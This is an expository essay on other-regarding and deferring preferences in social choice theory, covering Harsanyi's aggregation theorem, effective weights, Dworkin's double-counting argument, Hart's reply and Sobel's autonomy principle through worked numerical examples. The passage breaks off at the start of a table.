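# Deferring preferences and double counting in social choice

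## What a deferring preference is and how it can be counted twice

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgments into one collective decision. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes the field as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Much of it concerns aggregation rules, which are procedures for combining individual preferences into a collective ranking or choice. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is adding up everyone's gains and losses.

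*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) notes that economists standardly model a person as caring only about their own consumption. Yet some people favour policies that would leave them poorer. A preference about what happens to oneself is self-regarding, and a preference about what happens to other people is other-regarding. An other-regarding preference is deferring if the person wants whatever somebody else wants, so that it would change if the other person's preference did. Counting such a preference seems to give the other person extra weight, while ignoring it seems to take away the deferring person's say. This problem arises in welfare economics, in voting and in the design of AI systems that learn their goals from many people.

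Suppose a town has one vacant site, with room for either a park or a library. Ben would gain 10 from the park and nothing from the library. Cara would gain 12 from the library and nothing from the park. Ann would gain 3 from the library and nothing from the park, but she also cares, with strength 10, that Ben get what he wants. If Ann's concern counts, the park wins by 20 to 15: Ben's 10 and Ann's 10 against Cara's 12 and Ann's 3. If only self-regarding gains count, the library wins by 15 to 10. Everyone's situation and feelings are the same in both sums, so the result reverses only because the first sum includes Ann's concern for Ben.

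### Deference and what resembles it

Ann might back the park for several reasons, and not all of them raise the problem. We can tell deference from mere agreement by asking what Ann would want if Ben came to prefer the library.

| Why Ann backs the park | What she wants | If Ben came to prefer the library |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | That Ben get what he wants | She would switch |
| Independent agreement | A park, for her own reasons | She would still back the park |
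| Paternalistic concern | A park for Ben, because she thinks it good for him | She would still back the park |
| Trust in Ben's judgment | The better use of the site | She would switch, unless she already knew the merits of both plans |
| Fear of Ben | To avoid his anger | She would switch, unless he had no way to find out |

If Ann agrees with Ben because she likes parks herself, they have two separate interests in the park, and a rule that adds both counts each interest once.

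Paternalistic concern means wanting a particular outcome for another person whether or not that person wants it. As experimental evidence of it, Mori cites a 2007 study by Jacobsson and colleagues, which found that people preferred giving others a health treatment to giving them cash. A paternalistic person may also rank the outcomes exactly as the other person does but be more cautious about risk on that person's behalf, which Mori says happens in many health settings. Non-paternalistic concern means wanting another person to fare well by that person's own preferences, as Ann does when she defers to Ben.

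Trust and fear are harder to separate from deference, because in both cases Ann would normally follow Ben's change of mind. They differ from deference in what she wants. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argued that welfare economists go wrong when they treat a cause of a preference as its object. Broome was addressing other problems, but the distinction applies here too. When Ann defers, the object of her preference is that Ben gets his wish. When she trusts his judgment about town planning, his opinion is only a cause of her preference, and the object is a good use of the site. When she fears him, his wish causes her to back the park, but the object is to stay out of trouble, which makes her preference self-regarding.

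A second change of circumstances will distinguish these motives. Suppose Ann knows everything about both plans and votes by secret ballot, so that she no longer needs Ben's opinion or has to fear him. If she defers to him, she will still back the park. In practice, motives mix, and a ballot or survey answer in favour of the park looks the same whichever motive produced it.

### Utility numbers and Harsanyi's theorem

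The totals of 20 and 15 make sense only if a number can represent how much a person gains. A utility function assigns such numbers to outcomes, and economists can derive them from choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries second and coconuts least, and we assign bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is 0.5. If they are instead indifferent when the chance of the banana is 20 per cent, it is 0.2. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. If the person's preferences meet the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, they will always prefer the gamble with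 the higher expected utility.

The endpoints of such a scale are arbitrary. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant produces an equally adequate utility function for that person. Cara's 12 could be 120 without changing any of her choices. Adding her number to Ann's therefore requires a further judgment about how their gains compare. The park example assumes that someone has already made that judgment and put all the numbers on one scale.

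A common way to combine utilities is a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds the results. The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem relies on the Pareto principle, on which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Greaves states the theorem with a stronger version of the principle that covers uncertain options. On this version, if one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. If each person's ranking and the overall ranking also obey expected utility theory, then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, will reproduce the overall ranking.

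A simplified form of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument makes it clear where the adding comes from. Leave Ann out for a moment and give the town two sites, so that Ben can have his park, Cara her library, or both, or neither. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads brings both projects, and tails brings neither.
- Heads brings the park alone, and tails brings the library alone.

Ben has an even chance of getting his park in either toss, and Cara has an even chance of getting her library. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. If having neither project has a value of zero, half the value of both projects together must equal half the value of the park alone plus half the value of the library alone. The value of the pair is therefore the sum of the separate values. When only Ben's outcome is at stake, the Pareto principle also makes the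 overall ranking match his, so the value of what he gets is his own utility times some positive number, which is his weight.

The argument does not determine the weights, and Mori notes that Harsanyi left open how to assign them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights only by adding an impartiality premise that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That premise makes sense only if different people's well-being can be compared.

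The theorem is also compatible with more than one view of what belongs in Ann's utility. Harsanyi and most of his commentators take the individual rankings to be preferences, in which case Ann's wish for Ben is part of her utility and equal weights give 20 to 15. Greaves takes them to be rankings of what is better or worse for the person. On that view, the wish belongs in Ann's utility only if her own life goes better when Ben gets his way. If it does not, equal weights give 15 to 10, which is also a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described.

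### Effective weight

Equal weights on people's utilities do not guarantee equal weights on their interests. Mori writes a caring person's utility as a sum of everyone's self-regarding utilities, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much the person cares. Ann's coefficient on her own self-regarding utility is 1. Ben stands to gain 10 and she cares about it with strength 10, so her coefficient on his is also 1. Write *a*(*i*, *j*) for the coefficient that person *i* places on person *j*'s self-regarding utility. If society adds up the utilities of *n* people, the total weight on *j*'s self-regarding utility is

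*W*(*j*) = *a*(1, *j*) + *a*(2, *j*) + … + *a*(*n*, *j*).

This total is *j*'s effective weight. For the three townspeople it is the sum of each column below.

| | Ann's self-regarding utility | Ben's self-regarding utility | Cara's self-regarding utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's coefficients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's coefficients | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara's coefficients | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effective weight | 1 | 2 | 1 |

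The park scores 2 × 10 = 20, and the library scores 1 × 3 + 1 × 12 = 15. The total counts Ben's gain twice, once through his own preference and once through Ann's. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized what he called external preferences for this kind of double counting.

The result depends on how much Ann cares about Ben. If *c* is her coefficient on Ben's utility, the park scores 10 + 10*c* and the library scores 15. Ann prefers the park once *c* exceeds 0.3, because 10*c* is then more than the 3 she would gain from the library. The park has the higher total only once *c* exceeds 0.5. At 0.4, Ann would prefer the park for Ben's sake, but the library would still win by 15 to 14.

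Ng's *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) gives a starker case with two people. The first cares only about his own welfare, while the second values her own welfare plus half of his. Option *x* would give them welfare of 2 and 7, and option *y* would give them 6 and 2. Total welfare is higher under *x*, by 9 to 8. If the second person's concern for the first is included, the totals become 10 for *x* and 11 for *y*, so *y* wins. In Ng's words, the first person's welfare is "counted 1.5 times". Yet the second person herself prefers *x*, by 8 to 5 on her own utility function. Including her concern in the total helps bring about the option she likes less, whereas Ann gets the park she wanted.

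Effective weights have meaning only on a common scale. If a change of units doubles Ben's self-regarding utility, everyone's coefficient on it halves, so Mori treats direct comparisons of such coefficients as meaningless until the units are fixed. The measure also applies only to non-paternalistic concern. If Ann wanted Ben to have the library for his own good, her concern would not be a multiple of his utility and would have to enter the total as a separate term. Finally, the coefficients in the table apply only to Ben's self-regarding utility. If Ann and Ben each cared about everything the other wants, each utility would depend on the other, and the column totals would no longer be a simple sum.

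A person's column total also depends on how much others care about them, so someone with many friends or a large family could end up with more weight than someone with neither, and people who face prejudice could end up with less. Mori calls this a serious concern for methods that derive society's weights from how much people care about one another. It applies equally to the familiar method of scaling everyone's full utility from zero to one and adding the results.

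### Welfare, say and evidence

Whether Ben's double weight is a mistake depends on why the town counts preferences. It may count them because getting what one wants is part of a good life, because each person is entitled to a say, or because preferences are evidence about which plan is better. List finds a similar variety in the inputs to social choice theory, which may be welfare, preferences, votes or judgments.

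If the aim is to measure welfare, each benefit should be counted once. Ben's enjoyment of the park is one benefit, worth 10. If Ann's life goes no better when he has the park, including her concern for him counts the same benefit again and overstates the good the park would do. Ng distinguishes two forms of altruism. A "minding" effect is a change in one person's own happiness because of how another fares, such as a parent's delight in a happy child. A "concerning" effect is a willingness to choose what is better for others even at a net loss to one's own happiness. Ng would count the minding effect but not the concerning effect. Suppose Ann would take pleasure worth 2 in seeing Ben enjoy the park. Her pleasure is a separate benefit, so it can be added without double counting, which raises the park's total to 12. Her pleasure would have to be worth more than 5 for the park to beat the library.

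Some economists told Ng that pure concern cannot exist, since a person who chooses to help must be happier for it. He replied with a thought experiment in which the Devil makes you press one of two buttons within two seconds. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion each. You will lose all memory of this world, so you will feel no guilt or satisfaction afterwards. Ng expects most people to press the second button, even though it would make them less happy. This is a guess about a fanciful choice, not evidence of how people behave, but it does describe a concern that a warm feeling could not explain.

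The accounting changes if a person's life goes better whenever they get something they want. On that theory, Ann gains from Ben's park even if she feels nothing, and her 10 is a benefit to her just as Ben's 10 is a benefit to him. A critic who still holds that the sum of 20 contains a double count has to reject the theory or restrict it to self-regarding preferences.

If preferences count as each person's say, the question is how much influence each person has. Suppose Ann and Ben vote for a park and Cara votes for a library. The park wins by two to one, and nobody has voted twice. If an official replaced Ann's ballot with one for the library, on the ground that the library would benefit her more, the library would win by two to one and Ann's ballot would support the option she opposes. Ann's say would be counted twice if, for example, she gave Ben her proxy and then also voted herself.

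Checking for unequal say in a weighted sum means adding up each row of the coefficient table, whereas the welfare check added up each column. Ann's row totals 2, and Ben's and Cara's total 1 each, so if anyone has more than a fair share on this measure, it is Ann. One remedy is to give each person a total weight of 1 to divide as they like. If Ann splits hers evenly between herself and Ben, the effective weights become 0.5 for Ann, 1.5 for Ben and 1 for Cara, and the park wins by 15 to 13.5. Ben still has more effective weight than Cara, but only because Ann chose to give him half of her share. Anyone who objects to his advantage now needs a reason other than unequal shares.

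When preferences are used as evidence, the number of independent observations matters more than the number of people. Suppose the park and the library are equally likely to be the better plan for the town, and that Ben and Cara, judging independently, each pick the better plan 70 per cent of the time. Ben picks the park and Cara the library, so their verdicts cancel and the chance that the park is better stays at 50 per cent. Ann then backs the park purely because Ben does. Anyone who mistakes her for a third independent judge of the same accuracy will raise the chance to 70 per cent, but it should stay at 50 because she hasn't studied the plans herself. Ben's one observation has been counted twice, whether Ann followed him out of love, trust or fear. If she had studied the plans and reached the same conclusion on her own, 70 per cent would have been correct.

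## The case for leaving other-regarding preferences out

The best-known case for ignoring Ann's concern for Ben comes from the philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), and he reworked it four years later. Dworkin addressed a form of utilitarianism common in politics, on which a government should choose whichever policy best satisfies its citizens' preferences overall. He argued that even a government with this aim should refuse to ban private conduct merely because most people disapprove of it, since some of what the majority wants should not count.

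### Equal treatment and the swimming pool

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes the main steps of the 1977 argument, which run as follows:

1. Utilitarianism owes most of its appeal to equality, because a utilitarian puts each person's wishes on a par with everyone else's.
2. People have two kinds of preference about a policy. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference is for how goods or opportunities go to others.
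3. If a government counts external preferences, your chance of getting what you want will depend on more than other people's competing claims to the same resources. It will also depend on how much they respect or like you and your way of life.
4. A government that decides in this way does not treat people as equals. It engages in a form of double counting.
5. A utilitarian who wants to keep the appeal of equality should therefore count personal preferences only.

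Dworkin's personal and external preferences correspond to self-regarding and other-regarding ones. In his example of double counting, some citizens want a swimming pool so that they can use it, and others, who do not swim, want it because they admire swimmers. Suppose that 40 people would use the pool, 50 would rather spend the money on a theatre for themselves, and 20 would use neither but admire swimmers. If all these preferences are equally strong, the theatre wins by 50 to 40 when only personal preferences count. If the admirers' external preferences also count, the pool wins by 60 to 50, and the theatregoers lose only because nobody admires them.

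People who admire the swimmers may or may not defer to them. If the swimmers came to prefer a running track, an admirer who wants them to have what they want would switch to the track, while an admirer who thinks a town ought to support swimming would still want the pool. Only the first admirer has a deferring preference, so only that admirer's preference adds the swimmers' own wish to the total a second time. Dworkin's third step covers both admirers, because swimmers benefit from being popular either way.

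### Affection and contempt

Excluding hostile preferences has an obvious appeal. Chang retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen that compares two outcomes. In one, the government transfers some of a rich person's wealth to a poor person. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich person for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person has the same utility in both outcomes, so anyone who looks only at utility has to call the outcomes equally good.

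Admiring swimmers is nothing so ugly, but Dworkin excluded admirers' support too, because resources are scarce and extra weight for one person reduces the chances of that person's rivals. Ann's affection for Ben turned Cara's win by 15 to 10 into a loss by 20 to 15. Suppose instead that Ann has no feelings about Ben but resents Cara so much that she would lose 10 if Cara got the library. The park stays at 10 and the library falls to 5, so the park again wins by 5. Ann's affection for Ben therefore harms Cara exactly as much as resentment would.

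Chang describes a similar effect among people who wish nobody ill. A white man may be glad when black people succeed but gladder when white people do, because he identifies more readily with white people. If a government adds up many preferences like his, it will steer opportunities towards white people, even though none of those preferences comes from contempt.

The objection does not apply when everyone cares equally about everyone else. If each of *n* people cares about every other person with the same coefficient *c*, everyone's effective weight is 1 + (*n* − 1)*c*. The weights are equal, so society ranks its options as it would if nobody cared about anyone else. The exclusion matters when people care more about some than about others, so Chang directs it at altruism that discriminates between people.

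Dworkin's argument rests on equality and does not show that counting Ann's concern would misstate how well off people are. (Paul Milgrom's version of the double-counting charge, in the debate over cost-benefit analysis, does concern measurement.) Dworkin's argument may even require a government to overlook real benefits. Ng would count any pleasure Ann takes in seeing Ben enjoy his park, but Dworkin, on Chang's reading, would exclude the pleasure people take in the success of those they favour. A government that followed Dworkin would sometimes pass over the option that makes people happiest. He accepted this because he thought of a right as a claim that officials must respect even when overriding it would make the community better off as a whole.

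### Sarah's admirers

Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), gave the argument a new form. He first imagines a constitution that requires officials to count Sarah's preferences twice and everyone else's once. Nobody attracted to utilitarianism because it treats people equally could accept this. He then imagines a neutral constitution in a community where a surprising number of people love Sarah and want officials to give her preferences double weight in everyday decisions. These people are unhappy whenever she gets less than she would if her preferences were counted twice. If officials count that unhappiness, Sarah will receive much more than she otherwise would, and the neutral constitution will work like the one that explicitly favours her.

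Suppose a decision would benefit Sarah by 10 and harm other people by 15. With equal weights she loses, and with double weight she wins by 20 to 15. If ten admirers would each be worse off by 1 if she lost, a neutral sum also gives 20 to 15, because they add 10 to her side. With fifty admirers the sum is 60 to 15, which in effect gives Sarah six times the ordinary weight, although her admirers asked only for double.

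A utilitarian can reply that officials need not agree with Sarah's admirers, only take account of their disappointment. Dworkin answered with the case of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians can be neutral between someone who enjoys poetry and someone who enjoys push-pin, a simple game, because nothing in their theory favours either taste. They cannot be neutral about the Nazi, because their theory holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they must regard his view as false and his aim as unjust. If they must also satisfy his preference as energetically as any other, they have a duty both to defeat his view and to carry it out, which Dworkin called a contradiction.

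Dworkin aimed this objection at utilitarians who offer a complete theory of justice. He conceded that a more modest utilitarian could escape it by using utilitarianism only to choose a constitution for people who disagree about justice. That utilitarian could give the Nazi's favoured constitution the same weight as anyone else's.

Even against that target, it is doubtful that he found a contradiction. Chang points out that utilitarians can think a rival theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still hold that the disappointment of those who go on believing it counts. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) also argues that if the Nazi's preference prevailed in a utilitarian procedure, the justification for following it would be utilitarian, which undermines the Nazi's claim that his own theory is the true one.

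Chang nevertheless finds this kind of utilitarianism awkward. Officials would have to act partly as pollsters, and would sometimes leave people worse off in their own lives to satisfy political beliefs that the officials think are mistaken. But Dworkin's remedy would exclude a great deal. Someone who wants society to follow John Rawls's theory of justice, which is egalitarian but not utilitarian, holds a rival political theory, so a utilitarian would have to ignore that preference too.

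The argument is weakest against someone like Ann. Sarah's admirers want officials to change the weights, whereas Ann only wants Ben to have his park. She can want this while agreeing that his gain and Cara's matter equally to the town, just as a parent can hope their child wins a race without wanting the judges to cheat. Dworkin extended the argument from "Sarahocrats", who believe that Sarah is entitled to special treatment, to people who are simply fond of her. He thought that both kinds of preference compete with the utilitarian's own theory. Chang rightly disagrees, because people can be fond of Sarah without holding any theory that a utilitarian could contradict.

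Chang would exclude partial affection for a different reason. An ideal observer with equal concern for everyone might refuse to consider an interest that depends on unequal concern. But such an observer might also think that equal concern for Ann includes concern for what matters to her, including Ben's happiness. The disagreement is therefore about what equality requires, and H. L. A. Hart had attacked the 1977 argument on the same point.

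### Hart's reply

Hart, another philosopher of law, argued in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992) that real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. He saw nothing like that in the pool example, because the swimmer has one preference, the neighbour who does not swim has another, and "each of the two preferences is counted only as one". Ignoring the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", which Hart thought presumably just as bad.

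Hart also cited England's relaxation of its law against homosexual relationships in 1967. He thought that heterosexual liberals with nothing to gain for themselves may well have decided the outcome. He asked how anyone, including the defeated opponents of reform, could complain that counting those liberals' preferences had treated people unequally.

The charge of double counting fits hostile preferences even less well. Someone who wants a sexual practice banned is not adding support to another person's wish for some benefit, so nobody's interest is counted twice. Hart inferred that Dworkin really objected to the content of such preferences, above all the contempt they express, and not to their being external. He also denied that losing to such preferences insults a minority, since the result may mean only that they are too few and could win with more supporters.

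Dworkin replied that preferences in a utilitarian sum are unlike votes. If you vote for Sarah's success instead of your own, you have used up your vote, and an official who discards it cheats you of your share of power. But if you report a preference for Sarah's success alongside your personal preferences, the personal ones keep their full strength and your total influence grows.

The park example supports Dworkin. Ann's coefficients add up to more than anyone else's, and if an official removes her concern for Ben, her total equals everyone else's. But this is only because the sum puts no limit on anyone's total. If each person had a fixed weight to divide and Ann gave half of hers to Ben, removing that half would leave her with half of Cara's weight, which is what Hart means by undercounting. Hart's reply therefore works for ballots and any other rule that gives people a fixed share of influence,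 while Dworkin's argument works for an open-ended sum. Even under such a sum, the pool's admirers are a harder case for Dworkin, since people with no stake of their own have no influence left once an official ignores what they want for others.

Hart wrote before the example of Sarah's admirers appeared, and his reply does not answer the later argument. Officials could count each admirer exactly once and still give weight to the wish that Sarah count for more than other people. Dworkin asked whether they could do so consistently, and he said explicitly that this did not depend on whether anyone's preference was counted twice. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* similarly argues that double-valuing Sarah's preference is a moral inconsistency, whatever its effect on the total. Dworkin still thought "double counting" a fair description, but he said he meant it as a summary of his argument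 and did not insist on it. Chang is more critical of the phrase, because counting an external preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided on other grounds that it should not count.

Dworkin answered that whether a law insults people depends on how the government justifies it. Two governments might ban the same sexual practice, one because it has good evidence that the practice leads to violence and the other because the majority finds it disgusting. He thought the ban that protects people from violence did not deny equality, even though the minority loses the same liberty under both. The ban based on disgust makes people suffer because others despise the way they want to live.

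Dworkin thought that citizens could act on their convictions in politics, and that the liberals of the 1960s were entitled to campaign and vote for what they believed just. He objected to treating those convictions as preferences, to be weighed by number and intensity against the convictions of their opponents. He suspected that the liberals would have lost if convictions had been weighed this way. His argument therefore allows a government to consult people's opinions as evidence about which policy is better, because a government that does this is assessing people's reasons, not trying to satisfy their preferences.

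Hart had two broader complaints that these replies do not answer. If people need rights only where hostile external preferences are likely to prevail, they will have fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant. Excluding external preferences also does not stop a majority from suppressing free speech to protect its own prosperity or security, since those preferences are personal. A white applicant's preference that a law school reject black applicants to improve his own chances is personal too, so it would still count. Hart concluded that some liberties need a defence based on their importance in human life, however fairly a government adds up preferences.

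### Harsanyi's exclusions

John Harsanyi, whose aggregation theorem underlies much of the case for adding utilities, also thought that some preferences should be left out of the sum. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished people's moral preferences, which express an impartial point of view, from their personal ones, and used only the personal ones to define social utility. Chang notes that Harsanyi drew the line differently from Dworkin. Harsanyi classed extra concern for family and friends as personal, so he would have counted Ann's concern for Ben.

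He did exclude antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, which gives us a reason to help someone get what he wants but could never oblige us to help him hurt a third person out of spite. The sadist remains a member of the moral community and his other preferences still count, but the part of his personality that harbours the hostile feelings has no claim to be considered.

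Harsanyi returned to the subject in a 1988 paper, *Problems with Act-Utilitarianism and with Malevolent Preferences*. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who wanted to count every desire according to its strength, had argued that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Harsanyi observed that many weak preferences can together outweigh fewer strong ones. If each victim would lose 1,000 units of utility and each Nazi would gain 1, for example, the total favours the Nazis once they outnumber their victims by more than 1,000 to 1. Chang points out that discounting hostile preferences would not solve the problem. Counting them at one hundredth of their strength raises the critical ratio to 100,000 to 1, and only a weight of zero removes it.

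In the 1988 paper, according to Chang, Harsanyi came to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should ignore all external preferences, including altruistic ones, because of the nature of their own ethical theory. He took a similar position in a 1992 handbook chapter. *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* (Riley 2008) describes that position as allowing a utilitarian to refuse to count choices that show undue bias for or against other people's interests.

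It is less clear that Harsanyi changed his mind because counting benevolence would give an advantage to people with many well-wishers. That would be a good reason, given how effective weights work, but Chang credits him only with appealing to the nature of utilitarian ethics. Harsanyi's earlier principle of goodwill cannot explain the change, because goodwill towards Ann is compatible with helping her to help Ben. She is not trying to hurt Cara, even if Cara loses her library as a result. To exclude Ann's concern, Harsanyi needed a premise about equal treatment like Dworkin's.

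Riley doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude any preferences of this kind. They usually treat all satisfactions as the same in quality, whatever their source, so they have no basis for counting one person's satisfaction and ignoring another's. The objection is serious for anyone who counts preferences to measure welfare. Sarah's admirers are unhappy when she loses, and a measure of welfare that leaves out their unhappiness is incomplete.

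The political theorist Robert Goodin defended exclusion in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). According to Chang, he proposed that officials refuse to count certain classes of preferences in the sum. Goodin argued that the decision process itself provides a reason to do this, because a society that chooses to aggregate preferences limits which ones it can count. The society would still base its decisions on what people want, not on an official's idea of what is good for them.

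This reasoning applies most naturally to people who want society to ignore someone else's preferences, since they reject the procedure they are taking part in. It is much harder to apply to Ann, because she wants the town to satisfy Ben's preference, which the town has already decided to count.

### Mixed preferences

Officials can filter out preferences only if they can recognize them. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* records that critics have doubted whether a clear line separates personal preferences from external ones. Part of the problem is that Dworkin's definition, as Chang notes, does not specify what counts as a good. If the satisfaction of Ann's wish for Ben is itself a good that she enjoys, her preference becomes personal, and so does every other external preference. Dworkin must have had a narrower idea of goods in mind, perhaps one limited to a person's own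 sensory or physical experiences.

A single preference can also combine the two elements. A white person who wants to live and work only among white people wants something for himself, but only because he is prejudiced. Dworkin acknowledged in 1977 that the elements are sometimes "inextricably tied together" (quoted in Riley), and he treated a personal preference that depends on prejudice as external. Officials rarely know how much of each element lies behind a vote. Dworkin therefore wanted them to recognize rights to the liberties that external preferences are likely to threaten, rather than try to remove external preferences from every calculation.

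Dworkin examined mixed motives more closely in 1981, using the example of sexual images in public advertising. Some people may simply dislike seeing such images on the way to the shops. Others want sex to keep a special significance in their own lives, or resent what their neighbours get away with, and many people have several of these motives at once. He did not think better surveys would help, because our words for motives are too crude to separate them. Officials would be enforcing moral disapproval if they counted all the opposition, but they would disregard what people legitimately want for their own lives if they ignored it all.

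His solution was to let officials act on mixed preferences as long as the people they restrict suffer no serious damage, even by those people's own judgment. Officials could confine pornography shops to certain districts, for instance, if customers had to travel no further than people who shop for stereo equipment or second-hand books, but they could not ban private use. In the park example, it would matter less how much of Ann's support comes from concern for Ben, and more how badly Cara needs a library.

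Chang thinks that Dworkin excluded too much. Dworkin's filter would remove a preference for having less of some good provided that other people have more, because the preference depends on a moral or political theory. Chang gives the example of an ascetic who consumes little in order to leave more for others. A planner who applied the filter would have a reason to make him consume more than he wants. Likewise, if environmentalists find recycling satisfying because of their convictions, the planner would have to ignore that satisfaction and try to reduce their recycling, even by force if force were cheap enough. Chang presumes that Dworkin would not endorse such policies, but finds them implicit in his account of social welfare. They would violate the liberal principle that people should decide for themselves what to value.

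Broome's distinction between the cause of a preference and its object helps to explain the problem. An environmentalist's convictions cause her to want to recycle, but the object of her preference is how she spends her own time. Officials who filter preferences by cause will exclude hers. If they filter by object instead, they will include it along with the white person's preference for white company, because he too wants something for himself, so neither filter separates the two cases.

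The two cases do differ in their effect on other people. The environmentalist can spend her time as she likes without anyone else giving anything up, but the white person can have what he wants only if the authorities exclude black people. Ann's case differs from both. She asks for nothing for herself and wants nobody excluded, but the town has only one site, so Cara will lose the library if Ann's wish for Ben decides the outcome.

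## The case for counting what people want for others

If the town ignores Ann's concern for Ben, it still counts the 3 she would gain from the library, so it treats her as favoring the library, like Cara, although she wants the park. Someone with no stake of her own loses all influence. For example, if Eve would use neither the park nor the library and wants only that Ben get his way, leaving her out would not change the sum of self-regarding preferences.

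Excluding concern for others can also lead to a choice that nobody involved would have made. Suppose a council can pay either for a mother's evening classes, worth 5 to her, or for her son's music lessons, worth 4 to him. The mother cares twice as much about her son's gain as about her own, so she values his lessons at 8. If the council counts only what each person gains for themselves, it compares 5 with 4 and pays for the classes, even though both mother and son prefer the lessons.

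If the council aims to measure welfare, it may have done nothing wrong, because the mother was offering to sacrifice her own welfare and the classes would have helped her more than the lessons would have helped him. But if it aims to give her a say, it has replaced her answer with its own.

### Well-being and what people care about

Consequentialists judge acts by how much good they bring about, and most have taken that good to be people's well-being. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that this is a mistake if well-being depends on preferences. He asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Someone could choose the forest without thinking it would benefit her more. Anyone who ties well-being to preferences must either deny this or accept that well-being leaves out some of what the person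 choosing cares about.

If a theory holds that a person's life goes better whenever she gets what she prefers, all things considered, it implies that nobody can knowingly sacrifice her own good. Sobel also thinks such a theory penalizes fair-minded people, and illustrates this with a case discussed by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Desdemona and Iago have a cake to divide. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if the rest would otherwise go to waste, but she thinks an even split would be fair. A divider who gives equal weight to their stated preferences might settle halfway between them, giving Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter.

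Desdemona's share shrinks further if she accepts this method as the right account of fairness. She will then prefer the quarter she has just received, and the divider must compromise again between her new preference and Iago's old one. Her share falls to an eighth, then a sixteenth, and eventually almost nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow conceded that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but he found it hard to state a coherent alternative.

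Sobel in effect accuses the divider of double counting, because people like Desdemona have already weighed others' claims against their own. Desdemona gave Iago's claim equal weight when she asked for half the cake. The divider then weighed his claim against hers again, as if half were all she could want for herself.

Leaving moral preferences out of well-being could avoid the problem, but Sobel replies that the resulting sum would not cover everything people care about. An impartial sum reflects impartial concern because it weighs everyone's benefits equally, and self-interest because it includes each person's benefits. But many people care especially about their family, their country or their university department. These concerns are not impartial, and they often go beyond any benefit to the person who has them. Ann's concern for Ben is of this kind, so a sum of well-being leaves it out.

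It is also hard to say which preferences bear on a person's well-being. Sobel knew of only one reasonably developed answer, from the philosopher Mark Overvold, who counted a preference only if the person's own existence is essential to what she wants. By this test, Ann's wish to be there to see Ben enjoy his park bears on her well-being, but her wish that he enjoy it does not. The test also has the odd result of counting a person's wish to keep her own promises, even though keeping a promise can be a real sacrifice.

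Even a perfect test would not explain why well-being should be all that counts. Sobel imagines a customer who orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if she ignored her health, and she says ice cream. If he brings the ice cream, he cannot claim to have followed her wishes, because she never agreed that he should ignore her concern for her health. The council made the same mistake when it paid for the mother's classes.

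Sobel's alternative is the autonomy principle, which lets each person decide which of her concerns should receive weight, knowing how the decision-maker will combine them with other people's. He distinguishes a preference about the outcome from a preference offered as an input. When friends are choosing a film, "I'd like us to see this one" may mean that the group ought to see it, all things considered, or it may mean "this is my vote, but let's see whatever wins." Desdemona thought the divider wanted her view of the right outcome. If she had known that the divider would look after Iago's claim, she could have asked for the whole cake, and the compromise would have given them half each.

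The principle has a different result for Ann. She knows that the town will count Ben's 10 whatever she says, but she may still want to give him some of her weight because she cares more about him than about Cara, and an impartial sum will never reflect that. Ben's interest then counts for more than Cara's because Ann has decided that it should. Sobel's principle therefore removes double counting that comes from a misunderstanding, but not double counting that people choose.

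Sobel admits that people may misstate their wishes to get a better result. Desdemona's second answer is honest, since she would like the whole cake, but someone who wants only half might also ask for all of it as a bargaining move. He suggests giving weight only to what people want for its own sake, though a divider would have trouble checking whether they do.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises a deeper objection. A man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but other people do not owe him as much help with the monument as they would with food. Sobel thinks this objection concerns how much people can claim from others. His principle lets people choose where their weight goes without giving them more of it, so it covers only how to allocate "a fixed slice of the pie".

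### A fixed share for each person

Sobel leaves open how large each slice should be. The simplest answer is the remedy from the park example, which gives everyone a total weight of 1 to divide as they like. Suppose Ann again gives half of her weight to Ben, and their neighbour Dan gives Ben a quarter of his. Eve, who wants only what Ben wants, gives him all of hers. Ben and Cara keep all of theirs. Each row of the table shows where one person's weight goes.

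| | To Ann | To Ben | To Cara | To Dan | To Eve | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
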